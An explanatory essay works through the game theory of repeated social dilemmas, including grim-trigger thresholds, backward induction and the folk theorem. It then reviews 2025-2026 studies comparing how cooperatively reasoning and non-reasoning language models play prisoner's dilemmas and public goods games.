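# Short-horizon optimisation in reasoning models and its effect on long-term cooperation

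## When does cooperation pay in a repeated game?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Overfishing and a shared kitchen that nobody cleans are examples. Game theorists study social dilemmas through small games with fixed payoffs. In the last few years, researchers have had large language models play the same games, because companies increasingly deploy them as agents that interact with people and other agents.

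Several of these studies, from 2025 and 2026, found that reasoning models cooperate less than other models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before it answers. A non-reasoning model has had no such training, though a prompt may still ask it to reason. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compared the reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini with non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The distinction has since become less clear. Gemini 3 Flash runs with or without reasoning, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspect in *CoopEval* that developers now train even non-reasoning models on reasoning text written by earlier models.

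*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models such as Qwen3-8B and attributes the low cooperation of reasoning models to "short-horizon optimization", which means choosing the action with the best payoff in the current round and ignoring its effect on later rounds. Whether this is a mistake depends on the game. A far-sighted player would also defect in some games, but in others defecting forfeits most of the available payoff. The two cases are fairly easy to tell apart with some arithmetic.

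### A single round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave it its name. Jung and colleagues use the payoffs that are standard in this literature:

| Your move | Your payoff if the other cooperates | Your payoff if the other defects |
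| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation to defect and P the punishment for mutual defection. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate. Here, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

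If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. So defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The same reasoning applies to both players, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of N players receives e tokens and decides how many of them, c, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed:

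payoff = e − c + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each of seven players 20 tokens and used a multiplier of 1.6. Each token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, returns to the player who contributed it. That player therefore loses about 0.77 tokens for each one contributed, whatever the other six do. In a single round, a player does best by free-riding, which means contributing nothing and still collecting a share of what others put in.

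### What repetition changes

In a repeated game the same players meet again, so a move today can affect how the others play tomorrow. Researchers usually model this with a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. Counting the first round, such a game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average: two rounds at δ = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. The repeated trust game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a test for language models, runs at values from 0.70 to 0.95, or about 3 to 20 expected rounds. (Economists also read δ as a discount factor, a measure of how much less a player values later payoffs. The mathematics is the same.)

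The usual way to find out when cooperation is worthwhile is to assume that the other player uses a strategy called grim trigger. A grim-trigger player cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every remaining round.

Against such an opponent, cooperating throughout earns R in every round. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, the total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1−δ)

Defecting now earns T once. From the next round on the opponent always defects, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for P per round. The total is

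T + δP / (1−δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R) / (T−P)

The numerator of the threshold is what a player gains immediately by defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, and at δ = 0.5 both plans have an expected total of 6. At δ = 0.8 cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9, while at δ = 0.3 cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. Delaying the defection doesn't help, since a player who has cooperated so far faces the same comparison in every round. The textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* also gives a threshold of one half, using payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

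When δ meets the condition, two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect because the strategies remain best replies to each other from any point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach if they follow those strategies. This makes the threat of punishment credible.

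A threshold of 0.5 is surprisingly low. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation in a game that lasts two rounds on average, provided that neither knows which round will be the last. As Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, no punishment is harsher than grim trigger, so below the threshold no strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round. Milder punishments, such as tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move), need a higher δ. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, so deterring this requires 3δ ≥ 2, or δ of at least two thirds.

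The same reasoning covers the public goods game with seven players. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and each player gets 32. A lone free-rider keeps 20 tokens and also receives a seventh of 192, which comes to about 47.4. If everyone free-rides, each player is left with 20. Suppose that all the others stop contributing for good once anyone free-rides. The threshold is then

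(47.4 − 32) / (47.4 − 20) ≈ 0.56

so the group needs a slightly longer expected game than the pair does, about 2.3 rounds. In general the threshold is (N−α) / (α(N−1)). With a multiplier of 1.6 it rises from 0.25 for two players towards 0.625 for a very large group.

In a group, though, grim trigger punishes the contributors along with the free-rider. One free-rider lowers everyone's payoff from 32 to 20, including the payoffs of the six players who had contributed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let players target individuals instead. In each round a player could join an institution whose members received 20 extra tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from another member, and each token spent on a reward gave another member 1. The payoffs they report, 52 for full cooperation and 40 for universal free-riding, include those 20 tokens and so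 differ from the 32 and 20 above. Adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the threshold unchanged, although the option to punish does change the game.

### A known last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. Suppose instead that both know there will be exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow round ten, so the players treat it as a single prisoner's dilemma and both defect. In round nine, they know that both will defect in round ten whatever happens now. Defecting in round nine therefore can't lower their later payoffs, so they defect there as well. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. By this reasoning, called backward induction, defecting in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Each player finishes with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had cooperated in every round.

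A known upper limit has the same effect as a known length. If both players know the game can't go beyond round 100, they know they would defect in round 100 if they ever got there, and the argument starts from that point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, the standard model with a fixed continuation probability escapes this only because it has no upper limit.

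In experiments on language models, the prompt's wording about the game's length therefore matters a great deal. *CoopEval* uses a continuation probability of 0.8 for this reason, but it ran 15 rounds every time and gave later rounds less weight in the score to reflect the smaller chance of reaching them. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which treated the models' cooperation as a departure from backward induction. That benchmark didn't apply because the prompts showed only the current round number and gave no information about the game's length. The models kept average cooperation between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15, which can be equilibrium play in a game with an unknown end.

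Backward induction also depends on strong assumptions. Each player must be rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on. If Player One thinks there is even a slight chance that Player Two will do something other than defect every time, it can be rational for Player One to cooperate often. Players must also keep expecting each other to be rational and defect in the next round, even after a long run of mutual cooperation that the theory rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people actually play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

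Some theorists have changed the definition of a solution. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player follows grim trigger with a single probability that applies at every point in the game, so nobody can plan to defect only at the end. Full cooperation then remains a solution even when players know that round H is the last, provided that (H−1)(R−P) ≥ 2(T−R). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, three rounds are enough. The prediction that players will defect therefore depends on the solution concept, although it does follow from the standard one.

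### Cooperation as one equilibrium among many

The folk theorem is a family of results that apply when δ is high and the end is unknown. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields any given pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than mutual defection would. Players can therefore sustain permanent cooperation, but they can also sustain lopsided arrangements. For example, one player could cooperate every round while the other defects every third round. Their payoffs would average about 2 and 3.7, and both would still prefer this to mutual defection at 1 each.

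Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, because defecting is the best response to an opponent who will defect whatever happens. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium players will reach, so a model that defects in a long game may be making no error, given how it predicts its opponent will play.

People cooperate more when δ is high enough to support a cooperative equilibrium, but many still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played prisoner's dilemmas with a random end. By their seventh repeated game, participants cooperated in the first round 49 per cent of the time where δ was high enough and 14 per cent of the time where it was too low.

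One reason is that the threshold assumes certainty about the opponent's strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter test, risk dominance. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is a better choice than constant defection against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires δ ≥ 0.6 instead of 0.5. Participants cooperated 56 per cent of the time in games that passed this test and 16 per cent in games that failed it. As δ rises, grim trigger becomes the better choice at lower probabilities that the opponent is also using it. At δ = 0.8, a one-in-seven chance is enough. Persistent defection at that value is therefore harder to justify as caution, unless the player is nearly sure that the opponent will always defect.

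### What "greedy" can mean

People who call a model greedy may have any of three different things in mind, and the difference matters for what would fix it.

The everyday meaning is selfishness, caring only about one's own payoff. Selfishness is enough to produce defection in a single round, though a player who gave the other's payoff at least two thirds of the weight of their own would cooperate even there. In a repeated game, selfishness does little to determine whether a player cooperates, since the grim-trigger calculation above already assumes selfish players. Axelrod (1981) also framed the question as one about selfish players, in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*. More recently, in *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues told six language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, to maximise their own points. In a prisoner's dilemma that paid 1 for mutual defection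 and 2 for mutual cooperation, the models averaged 1.10 in a single round and 1.77 in the repeated game. Across the study's games and mechanisms, self-interest and equilibrium reasoning were among the most common reasons in the models' chains of thought.

Computer scientists use "greedy" differently. A greedy algorithm takes the best immediate option at each step, and a player who is greedy in this sense optimises over a short horizon, looking only at the current round. Such a player compares 5 with 3 if the other player cooperates, or 1 with 0 if the other defects, and so defects however likely the game is to continue. This happens only when the planning horizon is very short. A player who faces grim trigger at δ = 0.8 and looks just one round ahead cooperates now, because cooperating now and defecting next round is worth 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, while defecting in both rounds is worth 5 + 0.8 ×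 1 = 5.8. If the player makes a new plan each round, the calculation gives the same result every time, so the player keeps cooperating.

Under the last meaning, a player adds up payoffs over the whole future but assumes that the other player will not react. If the opponent's later moves are fixed, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating in every round in which the opponent cooperates and 1 point more in every round in which the opponent defects. Defection therefore gives the higher total at any δ, even with an unlimited planning horizon. The assumption is correct when the opponent ignores the history of play, and constant defection is then the best strategy.

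These players can look identical in a transcript that records only moves. Telling a model to consider its total payoff over all rounds should change its behaviour if it had looked only at the current round. The instruction should have little effect on a model that expects no reaction to its moves, and none on a model that has correctly reasoned backwards from a last round announced in the prompt.

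## Do reasoning models cooperate less than other models?

Reasoning models mostly cooperated less than other models in the two 2025 studies on which the claim rests. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five developers, mostly on single decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. With reasoning switched on, one model went from always cooperating to never cooperating, while another hardly changed. A third, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer.

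### GPT-4o with and without a chain of thought

Li and Shirado began by testing GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them all. The experimenters double the contributions and split them equally, so a contributor gets back 50 of their own 100 points. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200. A lone free-rider gets 250, and if nobody contributes, everyone keeps 100. If the game were repeated, players could sustain cooperation with a continuation probability of at least one third, a lower threshold than in the seven-player game. But GPT-4o made only one decision per trial.

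Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then asked it to write a set number of reasoning steps before its conclusion, and asked again whenever it wrote the wrong number. Cooperation fell by about 60 per cent with five or six steps. It was at 33 per cent with 15 steps, so the extra steps made little further difference.

Another experiment used reflection, in which GPT-4o was shown its first answer and asked to consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent. The figure must be a relative fall, because a rate measured over 100 trials can only change by whole percentage points, and it leaves the cooperation rate at about 41 per cent.

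An advantage of these experiments is that they change only the prompt and keep the model the same, but it is less clear what the prompt changed. In the five-step example that Li and Shirado give, GPT-4o clarifies the objective, works through the consequences of each option, compares them, and ends with "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest". The prompt gave the rules and asked which option it chose, but did not ask it to maximise anything. A request for numbered steps may make the question look like a textbook exercise, in which players are conventionally assumed to be selfish. The drop in cooperation would then partly reflect a change in how GPT-4o interpreted its task, and not only the effect of thinking for longer.

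### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado next compared models with and without built-in reasoning, again with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can give 100 points to the other, who receives double. Each player ends with 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, while a defector facing a cooperator ends with 300. They also used the dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say.

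| Non-reasoning → reasoning | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
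| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, but two of the model families fit this pattern poorly. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, already defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, which left little room for R1 to cooperate less. V3 may have defected so often because developers train non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models, as Tewolde and colleagues suspect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time with extended thinking on. Its differences of four and six percentage points are statistically significant, but tiny compared with those for the OpenAI, Gemini and Qwen models.

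The Claude and Qwen rows are the most informative because each compares a model with itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 4 points for Claude and 100 for Qwen. The other three rows compare separately trained models. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by the same developer have similar training data and foundations. But GPT-4o appeared in May 2024 and o1 in December, and a developer's training methods can change a lot in seven months.

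In the dictator game, the partner makes no decision and can't retaliate within the game, so a model can't go wrong by overlooking the partner's reaction. The reasoning models still gave less. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 per cent of trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16 per cent. This looks more like ordinary selfishness than short-horizon optimisation. It isn't a clean test, because the prompt left open the possibility of future interaction, and a far-sighted player might give now in the hope of a return later.

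Three further games measured whether the models would give up points to punish bad behaviour. In two of them, the model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from a player who had refused to share or had taken from someone else. When the victim was a third party, GPT-4o punished in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. When the model itself was the victim, both rarely punished, GPT-4o in 13 per cent of trials and o1 in 4 per cent. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Qwen also punished less than the non-reasoning versions in both games.

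DeepSeek and Claude were less consistent. Their reasoning versions punished less often on their own behalf but slightly more often on behalf of a third party, which both did 100 per cent of the time. In the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest share of 100 points that it would accept from a partner, and both players get nothing if the offer is lower. The minimum averaged 22 points for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, and 10 for V3. A player who cares only about the points at stake should accept any offer above zero, so R1 was further from selfish play. Li and Shirado conclude that the effect on punishment may depend on the particular model. The term "calculated greed" therefore describes the results on giving much better than those on punishment.

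Another problem is that wherever the model had two options, cooperating or punishing was Option A. Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position, and if reasoning weakens that bias, the result would look like a fall in cooperation. Position bias can't explain everything, since the dictator game asks for a number and shows a change in the same direction. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

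### Mixing GPT-4o and o1 in one group

To see what happens over time, Li and Shirado repeated the four-player public goods game for ten rounds. They ran every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 100 times. The players did not know how many rounds there would be. After each round, they learned what the others had chosen and received a fresh 100 points.

Groups made up only of GPT-4o kept contributing throughout, while groups made up only of o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time throughout. Li and Shirado report total earnings after ten rounds of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. These figures must be gains on top of the points that players received at the start of each round, because four players who never contributed would keep 4,000 points over ten rounds. Full cooperation would add another 4,000. With the starting points included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740,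 so the o1 groups ended up with about 40 per cent less than the GPT-4o groups. Comparing only the gains would put the difference at about 80 per cent.

In mixed groups, GPT-4o's cooperation declined over the rounds, and it declined faster when there were more o1 players. o1's cooperation rose modestly, but GPT-4o's decline outweighed this rise. In groups with two of each model, 57.5 per cent of players contributed at first, and the rate settled below 50 per cent. So o1's defection and GPT-4o's cooperation both depend partly on the other players.

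Within mixed groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. This is a consequence of the rules, as a free-rider gets the same share of the pool as a contributor and also keeps 100 points. It is more interesting to compare o1 with players in other groups. If GPT-4o contributes 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent, as they did at the start, the expected earnings in the first round are:

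| Group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | – |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 158 | 233 |
| Two of each | 120 | 195 |
| One GPT-4o, three o1 | 83 | 158 |
| Four o1 | – | 120 |

A lone o1 does very well at first. In a group with two of each model, an o1 earns only as much as a GPT-4o does in an all-GPT-4o group, even before GPT-4o starts to withdraw. Li and Shirado likewise find that free-riding reduces its own advantage as the game goes on.

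The experiment shows that groups of o1 do badly, but not that any single o1 would have earned more by contributing. A player who contributes alone loses 50 points in that round, and gets them back only if the others respond by contributing more.

### Fifteen rounds with a choice of institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a longer game with more ways to enforce cooperation. All seven agents in a group ran the same model. In every round, each agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. Each agent saw its own last five rounds and anonymous data on everyone else. Because the experimenters reshuffled the identities every round, an agent couldn't identify a player who had exploited it earlier and could only react to the group as a whole.

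The design comes from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which human participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average. In the table below, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution | Free-riding | Chose the institution with sanctions | Payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.40 |
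| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.83 |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more than every reasoning model, but it was mostly the two o1 models that free-rode. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed moderate amounts and rarely or never contributed as few as 5 tokens.

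Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns of behaviour over time. All four non-reasoning models became more cooperative. One Llama agent, for example, gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. Only o1-mini defected more over time. o3-mini showed no change at low and medium effort. One agent at medium effort gave 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, with much the same justification in the last round as in the earlier ones. o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview were unstable, switching between cooperating and defecting.

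The four patterns cover only nine model settings, so they are closer to descriptions of individual models than to general types. The unstable pattern consists only of the two models that were run once each, which the researchers attribute to their budget (one run of o1-preview cost $55, one of Llama 28 cents). A run contains 105 contribution decisions, but they aren't independent because the seven agents react to one another. A harsh punishment in round one can affect all the decisions that follow.

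Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print the reasoning of an o1-mini agent that started in the institution with sanctions, hoping to encourage higher contributions, and contributed 10 tokens. The other members, also copies of o1-mini, punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −10.7 tokens. In round two it moved to the institution without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it later cited the first round as the reason to stay away from sanctions. The agent was looking after its own payoff, but it was also learning from a bad experience.

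In robustness checks by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama contributed at least 85 per cent of its tokens under every variation, and o1-mini's contributions stayed low under most of them. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which makes cooperation more valuable and easier to sustain, o1-mini's mean contribution fell to 1.43 tokens. When they presented the game as a community project, its free-riding dropped from 69 to 46 per cent. They ran each variation only once, so neither change is strong evidence by itself.

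### Why did o3-mini contribute more and earn less?

In this experiment, only the three o3-mini settings vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed. The mean contribution rose with effort, from 9.28 tokens to 11.07 and then 12.57, the opposite of what the headline result would suggest. The payoff fell from 43.71 to 41.47 and then 36.95, which is below the 40 tokens each agent would have received if nobody had contributed.

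The rules make it possible to work out where the tokens went. Each contributed token becomes 1.6, so contributions raise the average payoff by 0.6 tokens apiece:

average payoff without punishment = 40 + 0.6 × mean contribution

Rewards don't affect the average, because one agent gives a token and another receives it. A punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. For GPT-4o, which almost never punished, the formula gives 48.2, and the actual payoff was 48.07. For o3-mini, it gives 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 at low, medium and high effort. The actual payoffs were lower by about 2, 5 and 11 tokens per agent per round, and under the rules only punishment could have caused these differences. The ratio of punishments to rewards also rose with effort, from 0.22 at low to 0.71 at medium and 0.88 at high.

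At high effort, these agents did poorly mainly because they fought, and much less because they kept their tokens. High effort had only one run, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the loss, but low and medium effort had five runs each and differ in the same direction.

GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, had a similar problem. It contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round, and it also earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low and medium effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' claim that the non-reasoning models consistently did better is therefore true for contributions but not for payoffs.

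### The reasons the models gave

Each agent had to justify its decisions in writing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these justifications into 15 categories, with more than one allowed per text. For decisions about contributions, the increasingly cooperative models and o1-mini compare as follows:

| Reason given | Increasingly cooperative models | o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
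| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Nash equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The last row shows that the cooperative models mentioned payoffs nearly as often as o1-mini did. Maximising payoffs came up in 84.5 per cent of their justifications. Their explanations of how to get a high payoff differed from o1-mini's. Llama wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Within a single round this is wrong, because in a group of seven only 0.23 of each contributed token returns to the contributor. It can be right over several rounds if others respond with rewards or higher contributions, and Llama did mention rewards. It is hard to tell from such a text whether the model's reasoning took later rounds into account or confused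 the group's payoff with its own.

These texts are also uncertain evidence about how the models decided. GPT-4o classified the justification each model gave in its reply, which may not match the reasoning the model did beforehand. In one late round, o1-preview argued for contributing all 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

### Problems that the two studies share

Both studies use GPT-4o as a main example of a cooperative non-reasoning model, but it may be a poor baseline. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the other eight models tested defect essentially every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o's cooperation also seems only loosely related to the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever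 the partner does. The models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of what looks like generosity in older models may therefore be a failure to work out the game, and correcting it through reasoning would make them cooperate more in some games and less in others.

The two studies also had different results for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado found that writing out its reasoning made GPT-4o defect in most trials. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to write its reasoning before each decision, and GPT-4o never free-rode. Their game lasted many rounds, allowed sanctions and let players choose amounts between 0 and 20, and any of these features could explain the difference. So writing out its reasoning doesn't reduce GPT-4o's cooperation in every setting.

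Most of Li and Shirado's evidence comes from single decisions, where defecting earns more whatever the others do. Such results can show that a model has become less generous, but they provide little evidence about whether it can sustain cooperation when current choices affect later rounds. Only the ten-round groups and the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues test that directly, and all the reasoning models in them come from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series.

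All of these models are now old, and newer reasoning models can be quite cooperative. In 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, de Melo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. But comparing them with older models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers also changed other things, including training data, scale and safety training. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison and recommend testing one model with extended thinking on and off, ideally with several reasoning budgets.

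## Does switching reasoning on or off matter in newer models?

In the few newer models that researchers have tested both ways, switching reasoning on or off barely changed how well they cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in both modes and got nearly equal payoffs in repeated games. They also found that almost every recent model defects in a single round, with or without reasoning, which removes the contrast the 2025 studies were based on. However, the evidence is limited and covers no model released since mid-2026.

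### Four games and six players

Tewolde and colleagues tested six players built from five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 used their low reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash took part twice, once with medium reasoning and once with none. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B are non-reasoning models, but the prompt asked them to think step by step. Only Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning was told to answer immediately and add no explanation.

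Each model was told to maximise its own points and saw neutral labels for the actions, such as A0 and A1. It gave a probability for each action instead of choosing one.

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, and two less familiar ones, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Undercutting a 5 with a 4 therefore earns 6, and repeated undercutting leads both players down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20.

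| Game | All cooperate | All defect | Best payoff from defecting alone | δ needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (second player) | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.625 |

The last column applies the grim-trigger formula. The repeated games had a continuation probability of 0.8, which is high enough for cooperation in all four games. The models were shown the previous three rounds. Players played every possible match-up three times in each game, and the study produced more than 50,000 decisions.

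### A single round

When these games were played only once, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, and their defection rate was usually 100 per cent. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time but free-rode in roughly 80 per cent of its public goods decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs give a rough check on this. A cooperative move takes 1 point from the player and gives the other player 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. The average was 1.10, which implies that players cooperated in about 10 per cent of decisions. GPT-4o alone could have accounted for all of this cooperation if it cooperated 58 per cent of the time. Some of its cooperation came from randomising rather than generosity. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

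The 2025 finding that only non-reasoning models cooperate doesn't hold for these newer models, because the non-reasoning ones defect too. Non-reasoning models may have changed, perhaps through training on reasoning text, or the prompt may be responsible. Li and Shirado gave their models no goal, whereas a model told to maximise its own points in a single round has little reason to cooperate.

Results from other prompts suggest that the cooperative baseline was never very stable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten cooperation games. These mostly lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. Affonso randomised the letters that stood for the options and the order of the options. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, cooperated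 in only 13 per cent of first rounds here. Llama-3.3-70B never free-rode in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but its cooperation rate in Affonso's games was 20 per cent. The games differ in several ways, including the announced ending, so it isn't clear which feature matters. But newer training can't explain the difference, because these are the same older models.

### Repeating the game

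To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. A score of 0.5 means players captured half of the possible gain from cooperation.

| Game | Single round | Repeated | Repeated, after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
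| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The rise from 0.07 to 0.59 happened with the same instruction to maximise one's own points. Most of the gain came from the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The public goods game is harder partly because three players have to cooperate at once, and one defector can lead the other two to give up.

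The last column comes from a simulation of users who gradually switch to whichever model earns more. All six players start with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, each player's share grows if it earns more than average against the current mix and shrinks if it earns less. The models themselves don't learn. In the repeated games, the players that cooperate well with one another take over, and the average rises to 0.99. In the single-round games, the same process lowers the average from 0.07 to 0.02 because it removes the few players that cooperate. Selection for high payoffs can therefore favour cooperation or work against it, depending on whether the players meet again.

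### Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning

Averaged over the four repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 ± 0.14 with reasoning and 0.65 ± 0.12 without. Those margins are wide, but they mostly reflect how much the four games differ from one another, and the four game scores alone are enough to reproduce them. A comparison within each game is more informative:

| Game (points per round) | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
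| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.772 ± 0.040 | 1.771 ± 0.039 |
| Public goods | 1.157 ± 0.010 | 1.198 ± 0.007 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 3.480 ± 0.020 | 3.541 ± 0.285 |
| Trust game | 9.571 ± 0.253 | 9.519 ± 0.134 |

These margins appear to be standard errors over the three runs. The difference is larger than the margins only in the public goods game, where the version without reasoning earned 0.04 points more, or 8 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. I think this is weak evidence, because it comes from only one game and three runs.

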